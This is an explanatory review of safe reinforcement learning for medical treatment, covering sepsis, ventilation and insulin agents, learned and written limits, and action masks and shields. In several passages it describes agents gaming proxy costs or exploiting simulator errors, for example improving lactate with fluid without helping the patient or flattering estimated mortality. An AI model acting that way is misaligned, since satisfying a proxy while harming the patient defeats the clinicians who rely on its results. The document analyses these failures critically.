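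They built a second set of simulators, for acute low blood pressure, from synthetic records and set a cost budget of 0.8 per decision. In these simulators, the cost of high lactate is half the excess above 2 mmol/L, up to a maximum of 2. An agent could therefore hold lactate at 3.6 and stay within the budget if nothing else added to the cost, although the simulator counts only levels below 2 as safe. Both population policies averaged about 3.6 in ten test patients, which may be a coincidence. They also kept blood pressure at 65 mmHg or more only about 53% of the time. Low blood pressure, the condition being treated, affected the reward but not the cost.

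### Harm, markers of harm and breaches of a rule

The three criteria in the sepsis cost measure different things. An oxygen saturation of 88% means the blood is carrying too little oxygen, which is close to being a harm in itself. A vasopressor dose above the ceiling is an action that may cause harm, and the agent can always avoid it. Lactate is a marker that usually rises when tissues receive too little blood, but it can also rise because a failing liver clears it slowly or because the patient is receiving adrenaline. The cost gives all three the same weight, but the safety results cover only lactate, so they don't show whether an agent lowered lactate by doing worse on the other two criteria.

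An agent can also improve a marker without helping the patient. In MedGym's basic equations for sepsis, fluid lowers lactate, partly by dilution, and raises both blood oxygen and urine output. Neither the reward nor the cost penalises fluid, and no variable tracks fluid building up in the lungs. The neural network may correct some of this, but the equations alone favour giving as much fluid as the software allows. For a patient with a weak heart, that could satisfy the lactate limit while causing fluid overload. Wang and colleagues warn that MedGym is a benchmark for comparing algorithms and has not been validated for predicting real treatment effects.

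*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) reports that agents trained with a lactate constraint earned better rewards than agents trained without one, over 100 evaluations for each of five random seeds. It argues that the constraint steers the agent away from treatments that briefly improve the reward while the patient becomes unstable. That may well be how the constraint helped the learning, but the best policy under a constraint can never earn more than the best policy without it, so the unconstrained agents had evidently not found their best policies. The result is therefore evidence that a lactate constraint is useful during training in a simulator, not that real patients would do better.

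The costs in the diabetes study count breaches of a written rule instead of relying on markers, so their accuracy depends on how well the rule is coded. The metformin rule prevents the agent from starting the drug when eGFR is below 30, but still allows it to raise the dose of drugs the patient already takes. If a patient's kidneys failed while he was on metformin, the agent could increase the dose without the software counting a breach.

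## Inferring limits from clinicians' records

Some limits can't be written down. Doctors know that a vasopressor dose can be too high or rise too fast, but the dangerous dose varies between patients and depends on their treatment so far. Researchers have therefore tried treating whatever doctors consistently avoid as evidence of a limit.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is a systematic way to infer limits from doctors' recorded decisions. Ordinary constrained training starts with a reward and a cost and looks for a policy, whereas the inverse method starts with a reward and the recorded decisions and looks for a cost that would explain them. Suppose a high dose appears to earn 8 points and a moderate dose 6, yet doctors gave 98 of 100 similar patients the moderate dose. If only the points mattered, they should have given the high dose, so it presumably has some cost that the reward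 leaves out. But an error in the reward can also look like a limit. If the high dose is really worth only 5 points, the doctors avoided it because it works less well, and there is no limit to find.

### Learning a cost from a patient's history

Early versions of the method let the agent try out actions, which is out of the question with patients. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, use only past records. Their sepsis data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, with 14,313 patients for training and 6,275 for validation. Each four-hour step has 48 patient measurements, the fluid volume and the highest vasopressor dose. The reward depends on the SOFA score for organ failure. The method has four steps:

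1. A neural network learns to imitate the doctors' doses and to predict each patient's next state and reward.
2. The program asks this network for courses of treatment with a very high total reward, which tends to produce more aggressive doses. It labels all of these invented courses, each ten steps long, as violations.
3. A second network, the Constraint Transformer, learns to assign a high cost to the invented courses and a low cost to the doctors' courses.
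4. An existing algorithm for constrained MDPs trains the treatment policy to keep the average learned cost within a budget.

A transformer is a neural network that can take every earlier step of a sequence into account. For a patient's history τ, the learned cost is

C(τ) = Σ wₜcₜ,

where cₜ is a cost based on everything up to step t, and the weight wₜ reflects how much that step matters. With costs of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 and weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the total is 0.60, most of it from the second step. Two patients with the same blood pressure now can have different costs if one of them has just had a sudden increase in dose.

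Training adjusts the second network to increase the average of log C(τ) over the invented courses minus its average over the doctors' courses. If every course has a cost of 0.5, the difference is zero. If the invented courses have a cost of 0.8 and the doctors' courses have a cost of 0.2, the difference is log 4, or about 1.4.

The labelling in step 2 is the weak point. Fang and colleagues found that most of the invented actions were within the normal range, so many of the "violations" may have been ordinary treatment. The second network could also distinguish the two kinds of course using features unrelated to safety. Gender and readmission status had valid values only 60 to 70% of the time in the invented data, so an impossible value would identify a course as invented. It is unclear how much the learned cost depends on such features.

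### The sepsis and ventilation results

The learned cost rose with SOFA score, lactate and mortality. Fang and colleagues take the link with mortality as evidence that the cost reflects the quality of the doctors' decisions. But the sickest patients die more often even when their doctors treat them well, so a cost that measured only illness would show the same pattern.

The policies were compared on equal numbers of patients who had survived and patients who had died, ranked by how far the agent's dose was from the doctor's. The score is the percentage of survivors in the half with the closest match, so chance would give 50%. DDPG is an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, and CDT is a constrained one built on a transformer.

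| Policy | Fluid | Vasopressor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, no limit | 50.95 | 51.45 | 51.15 |
| CDT, no limit | 56.50 | 62.45 | 58.90 |
| CDT, limit written by the researchers | 54.70 | 59.85 | 57.80 |
| CDT, limit written by GPT-4 | 52.45 | 60.15 | 56.35 |
| CDT, learned limit | 57.15 | 65.20 | 60.00 |

The paper's headline gain of 8.85 points is the difference between the first and last rows. Changing the algorithm accounts for 7.75 of those points and the learned limit for 1.1. With BCQ-Lagrangian, a different algorithm, GPT-4's limit did better than the learned one (57.88 against 54.49).

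The score also seems to favour agents that give very little vasopressor. The policy trained with the researchers' written limit, which penalised doses above 1 µg/kg/min, gave almost none but still scored 59.85% on vasopressor. As in the dispute over the AI Clinician, patients who were not given the drug were generally the least ill, so an agent that withholds it will match the doctors' doses mostly among survivors.

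The learned limit eliminated the doses it was meant to prevent. Doctors had given more than 0.75 µg/kg/min in 2.27% of decisions and DDPG did so in 7.44%, but the policy with the learned limit never went above 0.11, when a typical dose is 0.1 to 0.2. Fang and colleagues do not consider this overly conservative. That is hard to accept, because some patients in severe shock need much more, and the doctors whose behaviour was supposed to define the limit gave it to them.

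They also report a typical error of 1.13 between this policy's vasopressor doses and the doctors', compared with 0.32 for a policy that never gives the drug. An error of 1.13 is hard to reconcile with the policy's maximum dose of 0.11, which would limit the error to 0.43. The two results probably come from different policies or different scales.

In the ventilation experiment, the agent set PEEP and the share of oxygen. Its PEEP settings typically differed from the doctors' by 2.88 cmH₂O, compared with 5.51 for the next-best methods. But in the main estimate of the policies' value, a policy that always chose the highest PEEP and the most oxygen scored higher than the agent, 1.01 to 0.86. The paper gives no figure for how often the agent broke a ventilation limit.

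### Staying near the records for a whole course of treatment

In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) restrict the agent to combinations of patient state and treatment that are common in the records, where its predictions are more reliable. They also add two written limits on the patient's condition, but do not try to explain what doctors avoid.

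Restricting individual actions is not enough, because a series of ordinary actions can lead to an unusual state. Giving a litre of fluid is common, but giving one at every review for two days may leave a patient with more accumulated fluid than almost any patient in the records. The agent then has to choose the next dose with almost no records of similar patients to learn from.

The method works as follows:

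1. A program estimates how densely the recorded pairs of state and action are packed around any given pair. It sets a threshold so that a chosen share of the recorded pairs, say 5%, fall outside the familiar region.
2. A function g(s, a), called the guardian, equals 1 for a pair outside the region and 0 for a pair inside it.
3. A simulator predicts a patient's next state from the most similar recorded cases.
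4. Constrained policy optimisation trains the agent in this simulator. It maximises reward while keeping E[Σ γᵗg(sₜ, aₜ)] within a budget. Separate budgets cover oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 mL/kg per hour, which is 35 mL an hour for a patient of 70 kg.

All three limits are soft, and the agent can influence oxygen saturation only indirectly, because it gives only fluid and vasopressor.

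Yan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a policy within the guardian's budget stays in the familiar region for a set number of steps, though familiar treatments are not necessarily safe. With 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, their formula requires only 13 recorded pairs to draw a boundary around 13 patient variables and two doses. Hoeffding's inequality, the usual tool for such bounds, would require about 15,000. The proof assumes a polynomial boundary, but the experiments used the density threshold.

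They tested the method on 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis, also from MIMIC-III. Without the guardian, the choices of the agent trained in the simulator almost never matched the doctors', and its average reward was 7.7, compared with 73.5 for the doctors. With the guardian, its choices matched theirs 54.9% of the time, and its average reward rose to 111.0. It also had the largest reduction in time with low urine output of the eight agents tested, and the second-largest reduction in time with low oxygen. The guardian keeps the agent out of states where the simulator can't be relied on.

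The mortality result is much less convincing. Estimated mortality was 1.38% under the agent and 6.32% under standard care, a 78% reduction. But the estimate comes from the same kind of simulator that the agent trained in, so any simulator error the agent learned to exploit would probably also make its estimated mortality too low. In the two pairs of agents that learned directly from the records, adding the guardian raised estimated mortality, from 4.86% to 5.53% in one pair and from 4.81% to 5.17% in the other.

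### Two ventilator agents that stay close to doctors' actions

*Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepVent, which has no written limits. DeepVent relies on conservative Q-learning, the method that kept the diabetes agent close to clinicians' choices. Every four hours it chooses one of seven bands for each of tidal volume, PEEP and oxygen, which makes 343 possible combinations.

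Kondrup and colleagues compared DeepVent's settings with those of doctors and of an ordinary double deep Q-network agent. Most of DeepVent's tidal volumes were between 5 and 7.5 mL/kg, within the 4 to 8 mL/kg they considered optimal, and most of its PEEP settings were between 0 and 5 cmH₂O, as the doctors' were. The ordinary agent often chose tidal volumes above 15 mL/kg, which is more than a litre per breath for a patient with a predicted weight of 70 kg. It also valued some treatments at more than 1 point, the most any patient could earn, while DeepVent's average estimates stayed below that.

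ConformalDQN adds an explicit filter to the ordinary method. In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*, Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2024) trained a network to estimate how likely doctors were to choose each of the 343 combinations, using patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the same database. They then used 2,927 other patients to set a cut-off low enough for the doctor's actual choice to pass about 85% of the time. The agent picks the action with the highest estimated value among those that pass. If the cut-off is 5% and doctors choose three actions with probabilities of 40%, 15% and 2%, the agent may choose only between the first two, even if the third has the highest estimated value.

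The 85% is an average over all patients, so the filter could reject the doctor's choice far more often for an unusual group. When no action passes, the agent falls back on the unfiltered choice, which means the filter has no effect where doctors' behaviour is hardest to predict. An obvious fix is to call a doctor in those cases.

Eghbali and colleagues compared ConformalDQN with doctors, DeepVent's method and the ordinary agent. ConformalDQN mostly chose tidal volumes of 5 to 7.5 mL/kg and low PEEP. Estimated 90-day survival was 83.9% with ConformalDQN, 81.7% with DeepVent's method and 74.9% with the doctors.

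Neither paper reports how often its agent left the guideline range, although Eghbali and colleagues list the frequency of unsafe settings among their measures. Both rely on histograms and words such as "most". An exact count would also be impossible for DeepVent, because its band of 2.5 to 5 mL/kg spans the lower limit of 4 mL/kg.

Similar histograms are weak evidence that an agent treats patients as doctors do. Suppose doctors give one patient 5 mL/kg and another 8, and an agent gives the first 8 and the second 5. The histograms are identical, but both patients have the wrong setting. In *IntelliLung*, a European project on ventilator advice, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) found something like this in their agents. The agents' overall distributions of tidal volume looked similar to the doctors'. But when the researchers scored how well each setting fitted the patient's state and other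 settings, one agent scored −11.8 and another −167.8, where lower means less like the records.

### Learning ethical limits from labelled examples

Hospital records document what doctors did, but rarely the options they considered and rejected. One remedy is to ask people for examples of both acceptable and unacceptable decisions. In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) describe a system in which a teacher supplies such examples and the agent learns one policy from them and another from the reward. In their medical example, a drug typically works, but a doctor does not want a decision-support system to recommend it because of its effect on the patient's quality of life.

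An adjustable parameter sets how much weight each policy gets. At one extreme the agent follows only the learned limits, and at the other only the reward. As a simple illustration, let σ be the weight on the limits and score each action as σ × acceptability + (1 − σ) × reward. Suppose the unwanted drug has an acceptability of 0.2 and a reward of 0.9, and an alternative has an acceptability of 0.9 and a reward of 0.6. The drug scores 0.9 − 0.7σ and the alternative 0.6 + 0.3σ, so the agent prescribes the unwanted drug whenever σ is below 0.3.

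A dial of this kind makes the limit soft at every setting except the last, where the agent ignores how well the treatments work. To make the limit hard, a builder would use acceptability as a filter and let the agent maximise reward among the actions that pass. The filter would still make mistakes on cases unlike the teacher's examples.

Somebody also has to choose which clinicians the agent learns from, because two oncologists could easily label the same last round of chemotherapy differently. Rossi and Mattei leave open who should set the limits, and note that ethical views change over time.

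### Why doctors avoid an action

An action may be missing from the records because there are too few records. Suppose doctors use a treatment for 1% of patients in a given clinical state. Among 100 such patients, the chance that none received it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It takes about 300 patients to bring that chance down to 5%.

In IntelliLung, Yousuf and colleagues treated absence from the records as a sign of danger. They divided six ventilator settings into bands, which gave 26,880 combinations, and kept only the 1,870 that occurred in 1.25 million hours of ventilation. They argue that doctors avoid the missing combinations, such as very small breaths with very little oxygen, because they are unsafe. That is surely right for some of them. But the records average only about 47 hours per combination, and doctors use a few standard settings most of the time, so many harmless combinations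 were probably missing by chance. A combination's absence therefore does not show that it is harmful, though removing the missing combinations is still sensible for an agent that learns only from records.

Doctors may also avoid an option out of habit. DeepVent learned its tendency to choose low PEEP from one hospital's patient records from 2001 to 2012, and those records can't show whether the doctors had found higher settings harmful or had started at 5 cmH₂O and left it there. Shortages have a similar effect. In a hospital with few dialysis machines, doctors will often withhold dialysis from patients who would receive it elsewhere.

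Bias is the most troubling reason, because a filter can turn unequal treatment into a prohibition. Suppose doctors gave strong pain relief to 30% of patients who spoke the local language and to 3% of equally ill patients who did not. If the agent's data include language, or something closely related to it, a filter with a 5% cut-off would allow the drug for the first group and block it for everyone in the second, even though doctors sometimes gave it to those patients.

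The premise also fails because doctors do not avoid everything that is unsafe. Yousuf and colleagues concede that their agent may propose unsafe actions found in the data, and they note that doctors around the world follow the protocols for lung-protective ventilation poorly. If a third of recorded breaths were above 8 mL/kg, a method that learns from doctors' behaviour would be unlikely to infer a cap there. IntelliLung's list of permitted combinations is the same for every patient, so if a doctor once used a risky combination for an exceptional patient, the agent may propose it for any other. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes doctors' decisions are optimal, which may not be true.

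### When an inferred limit can become a hard constraint

A hospital can immediately make an inferred limit hard if it restricts only what the agent may do alone. If a proposed action is outside the range the records cover well, the agent must call a doctor. This rule assumes only that the records contain too little data for the agent to judge the action, not that the action is harmful. If doctors avoided the action out of habit or bias, the patient can still receive it. Calling a doctor causes a delay, and unusual patients will wait more often than others.

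An absolute prohibition needs much stronger support. The inferred limit first has to be written as a condition and an action that a clinician can read, as in the ventilation rule. A cost function learned by a neural network can suggest candidate limits but should not itself be the rule, since nobody can check what it responds to. Reviewers then need to know how many patients could have received the action, whether doctors avoided it in several hospitals and in all groups of patients, and what happened when they used it. They also have to give a medical reason for avoiding it. If the only reason is that doctors don't use it, the limit should remain a reason to call a doctor.

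The policy of Fang and colleagues in effect capped vasopressor doses at 0.11 µg/kg/min. Reviewers would immediately reject that limit because doctors regularly gave more. A ban on combining very small breaths with very little oxygen would be more likely to pass, because reviewers can explain the danger that the patient may not get enough oxygen, and the agent can always raise one of the two settings. Reviewers would probably also exempt patients whose blood is oxygenated by a machine outside the body, an exception that might not be apparent from the records.

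## Blocking forbidden actions at the moment of decision

Once a hospital has set a limit, whether from a guideline or from clinicians' records, software has to stop the agent from crossing it. A filter between the agent and the ventilator or insulin pump can check every proposed action before it reaches the patient. Builders can replace the agent without changing the filter. The simplest filters compare the action with a set of rules. Others also predict how the action will affect the patient, which makes them more useful but dependent on the accuracy of the prediction.

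### Masks and the nearest permitted dose

An action mask gives each action a number, m(s, a), which is 1 if the rules permit action a in state s and 0 if they forbid it. It turns the agent's policy π into

π′(a|s) = m(s, a) π(a|s) / Σ m(s, b) π(b|s),

where the sum runs over all actions b, so that the remaining probabilities add up to 1. Take the man of 175 cm whose cap is 565 mL per breath. If the agent chooses 600 mL with a probability of 50%, 500 mL with 30% and 420 mL with 20%, the mask removes 600 mL and the other two rise to 60% and 40%. A mask can equally stop a bed-allocation controller from choosing a full ward.

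Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the filtered policy as

π′(a|s) = Softmax(log π(a|s) + M(s, a)).

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If M is minus infinity for every forbidden action and zero for the rest, this is the same mask. But Kwon and colleagues used finite penalties of 5, 10 or 15. A penalty of 5 divides an action's probability by about 148 before softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, which leaves the 600 mL breath at 0.7%. An agent that faced the same choice every five minutes would still choose that breath about twice a day. A filter can therefore be a soft constraint, and a reviewer has to check the size of the penalty in the code to know whether it is.

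For a dose or another continuous setting, builders can use projection, in which the software replaces a forbidden value with the nearest permitted one. If the limit on tidal volume is 565 mL, a proposed 600 mL becomes 565 mL. Projection ignores the agent's value estimates for the alternatives. If the agent scores 600 mL at 9 points, 565 mL at 5 and 420 mL at 8, projection gives the patient 565 mL, while a mask would let the agent choose 420 mL. Projection also tends to put patients exactly at the limit. When several settings change at once, builders must decide how to compare distances in different units, such as whether a 1 cmH₂O change in PEEP is equivalent to a 10 mL or a 100 mL change in tidal volume.

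Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions*, observe that current offline methods struggle with ventilators because some settings are continuous and others discrete. Many agents choose a band of values instead of a number, so the filter has to check the number that the ventilator finally receives. One of the bands that Kondrup and colleagues used spans the lower limit of 4 mL/kg. A mask would therefore have to forbid some acceptable breaths or permit some that are too small.

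### Shields that look ahead

A mask that checks only the patient's current state can permit an action with bad consequences. The ventilation rule, for example, permitted a breath of 560 mL that would have raised the man's plateau pressure from 29 to about 35. A shield that predicts the pressure would limit the breath to about 445 mL (423 × 20/19), given his PEEP of 10 and present breath of 423 mL. This is the largest breath that keeps the pressure from exceeding 30 if his lungs stay equally stiff.

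*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to build a shield with a mathematical guarantee. The shield can sit before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or sit after the agent and replace only its unsafe choices. The second arrangement works even with a finished policy that nobody can retrain. If the agent ranks several actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

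Software builds the shield from a rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of everything the environment might do. It treats the problem as a game against the environment and computes W, the set of states from which a controller can still obey the rule forever, even if the environment always makes the worst possible move. The shield permits an action only if every next state the model allows is in W.

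One of the paper's examples is a tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in one to two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and once the valve is opened or closed it must stay that way for three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. From 94, three seconds of inflow at the highest rate could fill the tank to 100, and by the time an alarm went off at 99 it would be too late to close the valve. Insulin has a similar delay, since a dose can't be taken back and keeps lowering glucose long after it is given.

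With such a shield, the agent always obeys the rule during and after training, whatever learning algorithm it uses. It always has at least one permitted action, because every state in W has an action that leads back into W. The shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a breach in some environment consistent with the model.

The proof needs a correct model, a correct rule and correct readings. If the real environment does something the model excludes, the construction counts this as a win for the controller, and the guarantee lapses without warning. The shield enforces the rule as written, even if obeying it harms the patient. It also needs to start inside W, but a patient may arrive with dangerously low glucose. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid mazes, a simulated car, a submarine video game and the water tank. The shielded agents never broke the rules and did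 at least as well as unshielded ones, but the water tank's workings were known in advance.

A shield could cover every possible patient by assuming the worst case. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 20 mg/dL in some patients and 80 in others. For a patient at 130 mg/dL with no insulin active, a shield that must keep everyone at 70 or above permits only 0.75 units, which lowers a resistant patient's glucose by just 15. Builders therefore usually predict each patient's response, though the prediction may be wrong.

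### A dose of insulin that the shield cuts

Suppose a patient's glucose is 130 mg/dL and the rule is that predicted glucose must not fall below 70. One unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 40, a number known as the insulin sensitivity. One unit from an earlier dose is still active, and the agent proposes another 1.5. Leaving out meals and exercise, the shield predicts

130 − 40 × (1 + 1.5) = 30 mg/dL,

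which could be fatal. The largest dose u that satisfies 130 − 40 × (1 + u) ≥ 70 is 0.5 units, so the shield cuts the dose to 0.5 and predicts exactly 70.

Now suppose one unit actually lowers this patient's glucose by 60. The shield still permits 0.5 units and still predicts 70, but the patient's glucose falls to 130 − 60 × 1.5 = 40. The right dose was zero, because the insulin already active would have lowered glucose to 70 alone. The software ran as written, and its log records the decision as safe.

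The other two assumptions matter just as much. If the sensitivity really is 40 but the sensor reads 130 when the true level is 110, the permitted half unit takes the patient to 50. If the programmer forgot to count active insulin, the shield predicts 130 − 40 × 1.5 = 70 for the agent's original proposal and allows all 1.5 units, which takes the patient to 30.

A safety margin helps with small errors. With a threshold of 80 instead of 70, the shield permits only 0.25 units, and the patient stays at 70 or above as long as the true sensitivity is no more than 48. If the true sensitivity were 60, the patient's level would still fall to 55.

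Kwon and colleagues state this reasoning as a theorem. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the predictor never overestimates glucose by more than ε over the prediction period. If the shield's threshold is 70 + ε, any action the shield allows keeps true glucose at 70 or above for that period, with probability at least 1 − α. This follows because true glucose is at least the predicted level minus ε, and the predicted level is at least 70 + ε.

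The theorem applies to each decision separately. If α, the chance that the predictor is too optimistic by more than the margin, is 1% and the agent decides every five minutes, such errors could happen about three times a day. Kwon and colleagues chose a margin of 10 mg/dL, roughly twice their predictor's typical error of 4.4. But in another of their tests, on unseen patients with type 1 diabetes, its average error was 30.0 mg/dL for children, 16.3 for adolescents and 12.8 for adults. With errors this large, a margin of 10 can't make α small, so any evidence of benefit for these patients has to come from the experiments rather than the theorem.

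### Unseen patients in a diabetes simulator

In those experiments, Kwon and colleagues used simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one, in groups of ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Every five minutes, an agent could recommend insulin, carbohydrate, both or neither. They trained agents on one patient from each group, one simulated day at a time, using eight algorithms for constrained MDPs. They then tested each agent for a simulated week on the other nine patients in its group.

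They measured time in range, the percentage of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and a risk index. The index averages 10f(G)² over all glucose readings G, where f(G) = 1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381). For a single reading, 10f(G)² is close to zero at 112 mg/dL, about 8 at 70 or 180, and about 22 at 50 or 250.

Seven of the eight algorithms kept their training patients in range 83 to 89% of the time, with a risk index of 3.3 to 4.8. All seven met the targets of more than 80% in range and a risk index below 5. On unseen patients, their time in range was 74 to 78% and their risk index was 5.7 to 6.6, so none met either target. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) fell from 87.3% to 76.7%, and its risk index rose from 4.1 to 5.7. PPO-Lag, which uses the multiplier and update loop described earlier, fell from 85.3% to 75.2%, and its index rose from 4.1 to 6.2. A drop of ten percentage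 points means nearly two and a half fewer hours in range each day. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, kept even its training patient in range less than 40% of the time.

MedGym's sepsis agents showed a similar weakness, because their lactate limit helped only in the simulator they had trained on. Training on one patient probably makes the diabetes gap larger than it would be for an agent trained on hundreds. On the other hand, even the "unshielded" diabetes agents had some protection, because the simulator blocks insulin when glucose is below 70 and blocks a second dose within an hour.

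Kwon and colleagues then compared two shields. The predictive shield uses a neural network that adapts to each patient's recent history and forecasts glucose for up to two hours. It penalises actions that lead to a predicted low or high. The rule-based shield has three fixed rules:

- Below 70, give 15 g of carbohydrate and no insulin.
- Above 250, give insulin, unless two or more units are still active.
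- Below 100 and falling, give no insulin.

The table shows the percentage of time in range on unseen patients, with the risk index in brackets.

| Diabetes and algorithm | No shield | Fixed rules | Predictive shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, CPO | 81.7 (4.8) | 82.7 (6.0) | 86.9 (3.2) |
| Type 1, PPO-Lag | 78.7 (5.5) | 73.2 (9.4) | 85.8 (3.9) |
| Type 2 with pump, CPO | 82.3 (4.7) | 78.6 (6.7) | 95.2 (2.0) |
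| Type 2 with pump, PPO-Lag | 80.1 (4.9) | 72.6 (8.2) | 93.6 (2.5) |
| Type 2 without pump, CPO | 75.8 (6.2) | 76.9 (6.6) | 80.2 (5.3) |
| Type 2 without pump, PPO-Lag | 77.6 (6.0) | 76.8 (7.2) | 81.8 (4.9) |

The paper's headline gain of 13 to 14 points comes from CPO and PPO-Lag in type 2 diabetes with a pump. Averaged over all eight algorithms, the predictive shield added 4.6 points in type 1, 7.2 in type 2 with a pump and 4.0 in type 2 without a pump. Results also varied considerably between the three training runs. The shield barely helped PCPO, because it can only shift probability among the actions that a policy proposes.

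The fixed rules worsened the risk index in 23 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type, and in those 23 low readings became rarer and high readings more common. With PPO-Lag in type 1, for example, lows fell from 13.3% to 3.5% and highs rose from 2.0% to 14.2%. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to a cycle of corrections. When glucose passes 250, the rules force a dose of insulin, which overshoots. Glucose then drops below 70, the rules force carbohydrate, and glucose rises again. The ban on insulin below 100 probably adds to the highs, since it can block a dose the patient needs before a meal.

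This is a serious warning for anyone planning to put a few guideline thresholds in front of an agent, but it doesn't show that fixed rules fail in general. Two of the three rules are commands to act, and the cycle depends on them. Testing the prohibitions alone would have shown how much of the damage the commands did. A hospital might also prefer the fixed rules for some patients, because a severe low can kill within hours while a high usually does harm more slowly. With CPO in type 1, the fixed rules cut lows from 12.4% to 1.8%, compared with 5.5% under the predictive shield.

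The predictive shield's results also come from favourable conditions. Its neural network learned from the same simulator that produced the test patients, and it could use each patient's history, so part of the gain may come from better information rather than from shielding. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress may invalidate its forecasts. When patients followed only half the recommendations, PPO-Lag with the shield still kept them in range 80.7% of the time, compared with 84.4% when they followed all of them. The paper reports each figure for the penalty size that gave the best result.

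### Guidelines as limits and guidelines as rewards

The ventilation agents described earlier were mostly designed to be safe by staying close to what doctors do. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) lists them alongside a framework that starts from written guidelines. That framework, presented in *Guideline-informed reinforcement learning for mechanical ventilation in critical care* (den Hengst, Otten and colleagues, 2024), divides guideline advice into two kinds and treats each differently.

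Advice about what to do, such as a range for a ventilator setting, becomes a strict filter on actions. If the advice is instead a target for the patient's condition, such as a blood value, the agent gets an extra reward when the patient meets it. This division makes sense because a filter controls only the settings the agent chooses.

They applied the framework to records from MIMIC-III, the Boston database. Filtered agents were more likely to choose a safe action than unfiltered agents, with little loss of estimated reward, whether the filter was added during learning or afterwards. The extra reward had no positive effect. In a model-based estimate, expected mortality was also lower under the filtered agents than under the clinicians.

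The result for safe actions is by far the more solid of these, since a strict filter always follows the rules its programmers encoded. The mortality estimate rests on little data because few of the recorded patients had received treatment like the agents' choices, particularly when the agent always took its single preferred action. The learned policies also used a wider variety of settings than clinicians did. The failure of the extra reward is weak evidence against rewards in general, since a different size of reward might have worked, and an evaluation with so few usable records could easily miss a small benefit.

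Fixed ranges may still be too crude for some patients. *The “respiratory envelope”, an aviation-inspired framework for patient tailored mechanical ventilation* proposes limits that depend jointly on several ventilator settings, the patient's characteristics and time. The framework is modelled on an aircraft's flight envelope, in which the safe range of one quantity, such as speed, depends on others, such as the load on the wings. Engineers map an aircraft's limits by calculation and then by test flights that gradually approach them. Nobody can test a patient that way, so the limits of a respiratory envelope would have to come from physiology and past records.

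### Training with the shield on or off

Builders can keep an agent from planning on actions that the filter will later block if they apply the limits while the program learns the value of each action:

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, b), with the maximum over permitted actions b only.

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows. This also works offline, because it changes only how the program uses the records.

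When a shield replaces an agent's actions during training, builders have to decide what the agent should learn from the replacement. Suppose the agent proposes 1.5 units of insulin and the shield gives 0.5. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options. The training program can assign the reward earned by the 0.5 units to the proposal of 1.5, which gives the agent no reason to stop proposing 1.5. Or it can penalize the proposal, so that the agent learns to avoid it.

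Punishment seems the better choice in medicine. If the shield stops working during a software update, an unpunished agent delivers 1.5 units and the patient's glucose falls to 30, while a punished agent will probably have learned to propose 0.5. But punishment can hurt performance. In one of the grid mazes, only an unpunished agent that ranked three actions at a time found the best route. With either option, the shield is still needed after training, because even a punished agent may occasionally propose an unsafe action.

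The agent also needs all the information the shield uses. If a rule forbids a second dose within an hour and the agent's data do not include the time of the last dose, the shield will sometimes allow a proposed dose and sometimes block it, and the agent cannot learn why. The convergence proof by Alshiekh and colleagues also requires the shield to choose replacement actions in a fixed pattern over time. A doctor who takes over may well act differently next year, so the proof does not cover a shield that hands cases to doctors, although such a shield still enforces its limits just as strictly.

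### When no action is permitted

A shield used in a hospital will run out of safe actions, though in theory it never does, because patients arrive in states that no controller could have prevented, measurements go missing and rules conflict. For example, a patient with a glucose level of 130 mg/dL and two units of insulin still active, each lowering glucose by 40 mg/dL, is on course to fall to 50 mg/dL even if the agent gives no more insulin. An agent that controls only insulin has no safe action left, so someone has to give the patient sugar.

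When every action is forbidden, software can fail without anyone noticing. A strict mask makes the formula divide zero by zero, while finite penalties have no effect, because subtracting 5 from every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The diabetes shield has a related weakness because it checks only the insulin doses that the policy rates most likely. If it penalises all of those, probability shifts to doses it never checked. For example, if the checked doses together had 95% of the probability and each receives a penalty of 5, the unchecked doses' share rises from 5% to 89%. A separate penalty on larger doses covers some of the unchecked ones.

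Kwon and colleagues gave their shield an emergency rule. Below 60 mg/dL, it steers the agent toward rescue carbohydrate and away from insulin, whatever the forecast. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, they turned the forecasts off because small errors in that range made the shield recommend carbohydrate repeatedly. This may be a sensible way to stop the repeated corrections, but it leaves the agent with the least supervision when glucose is just above the dangerous range.

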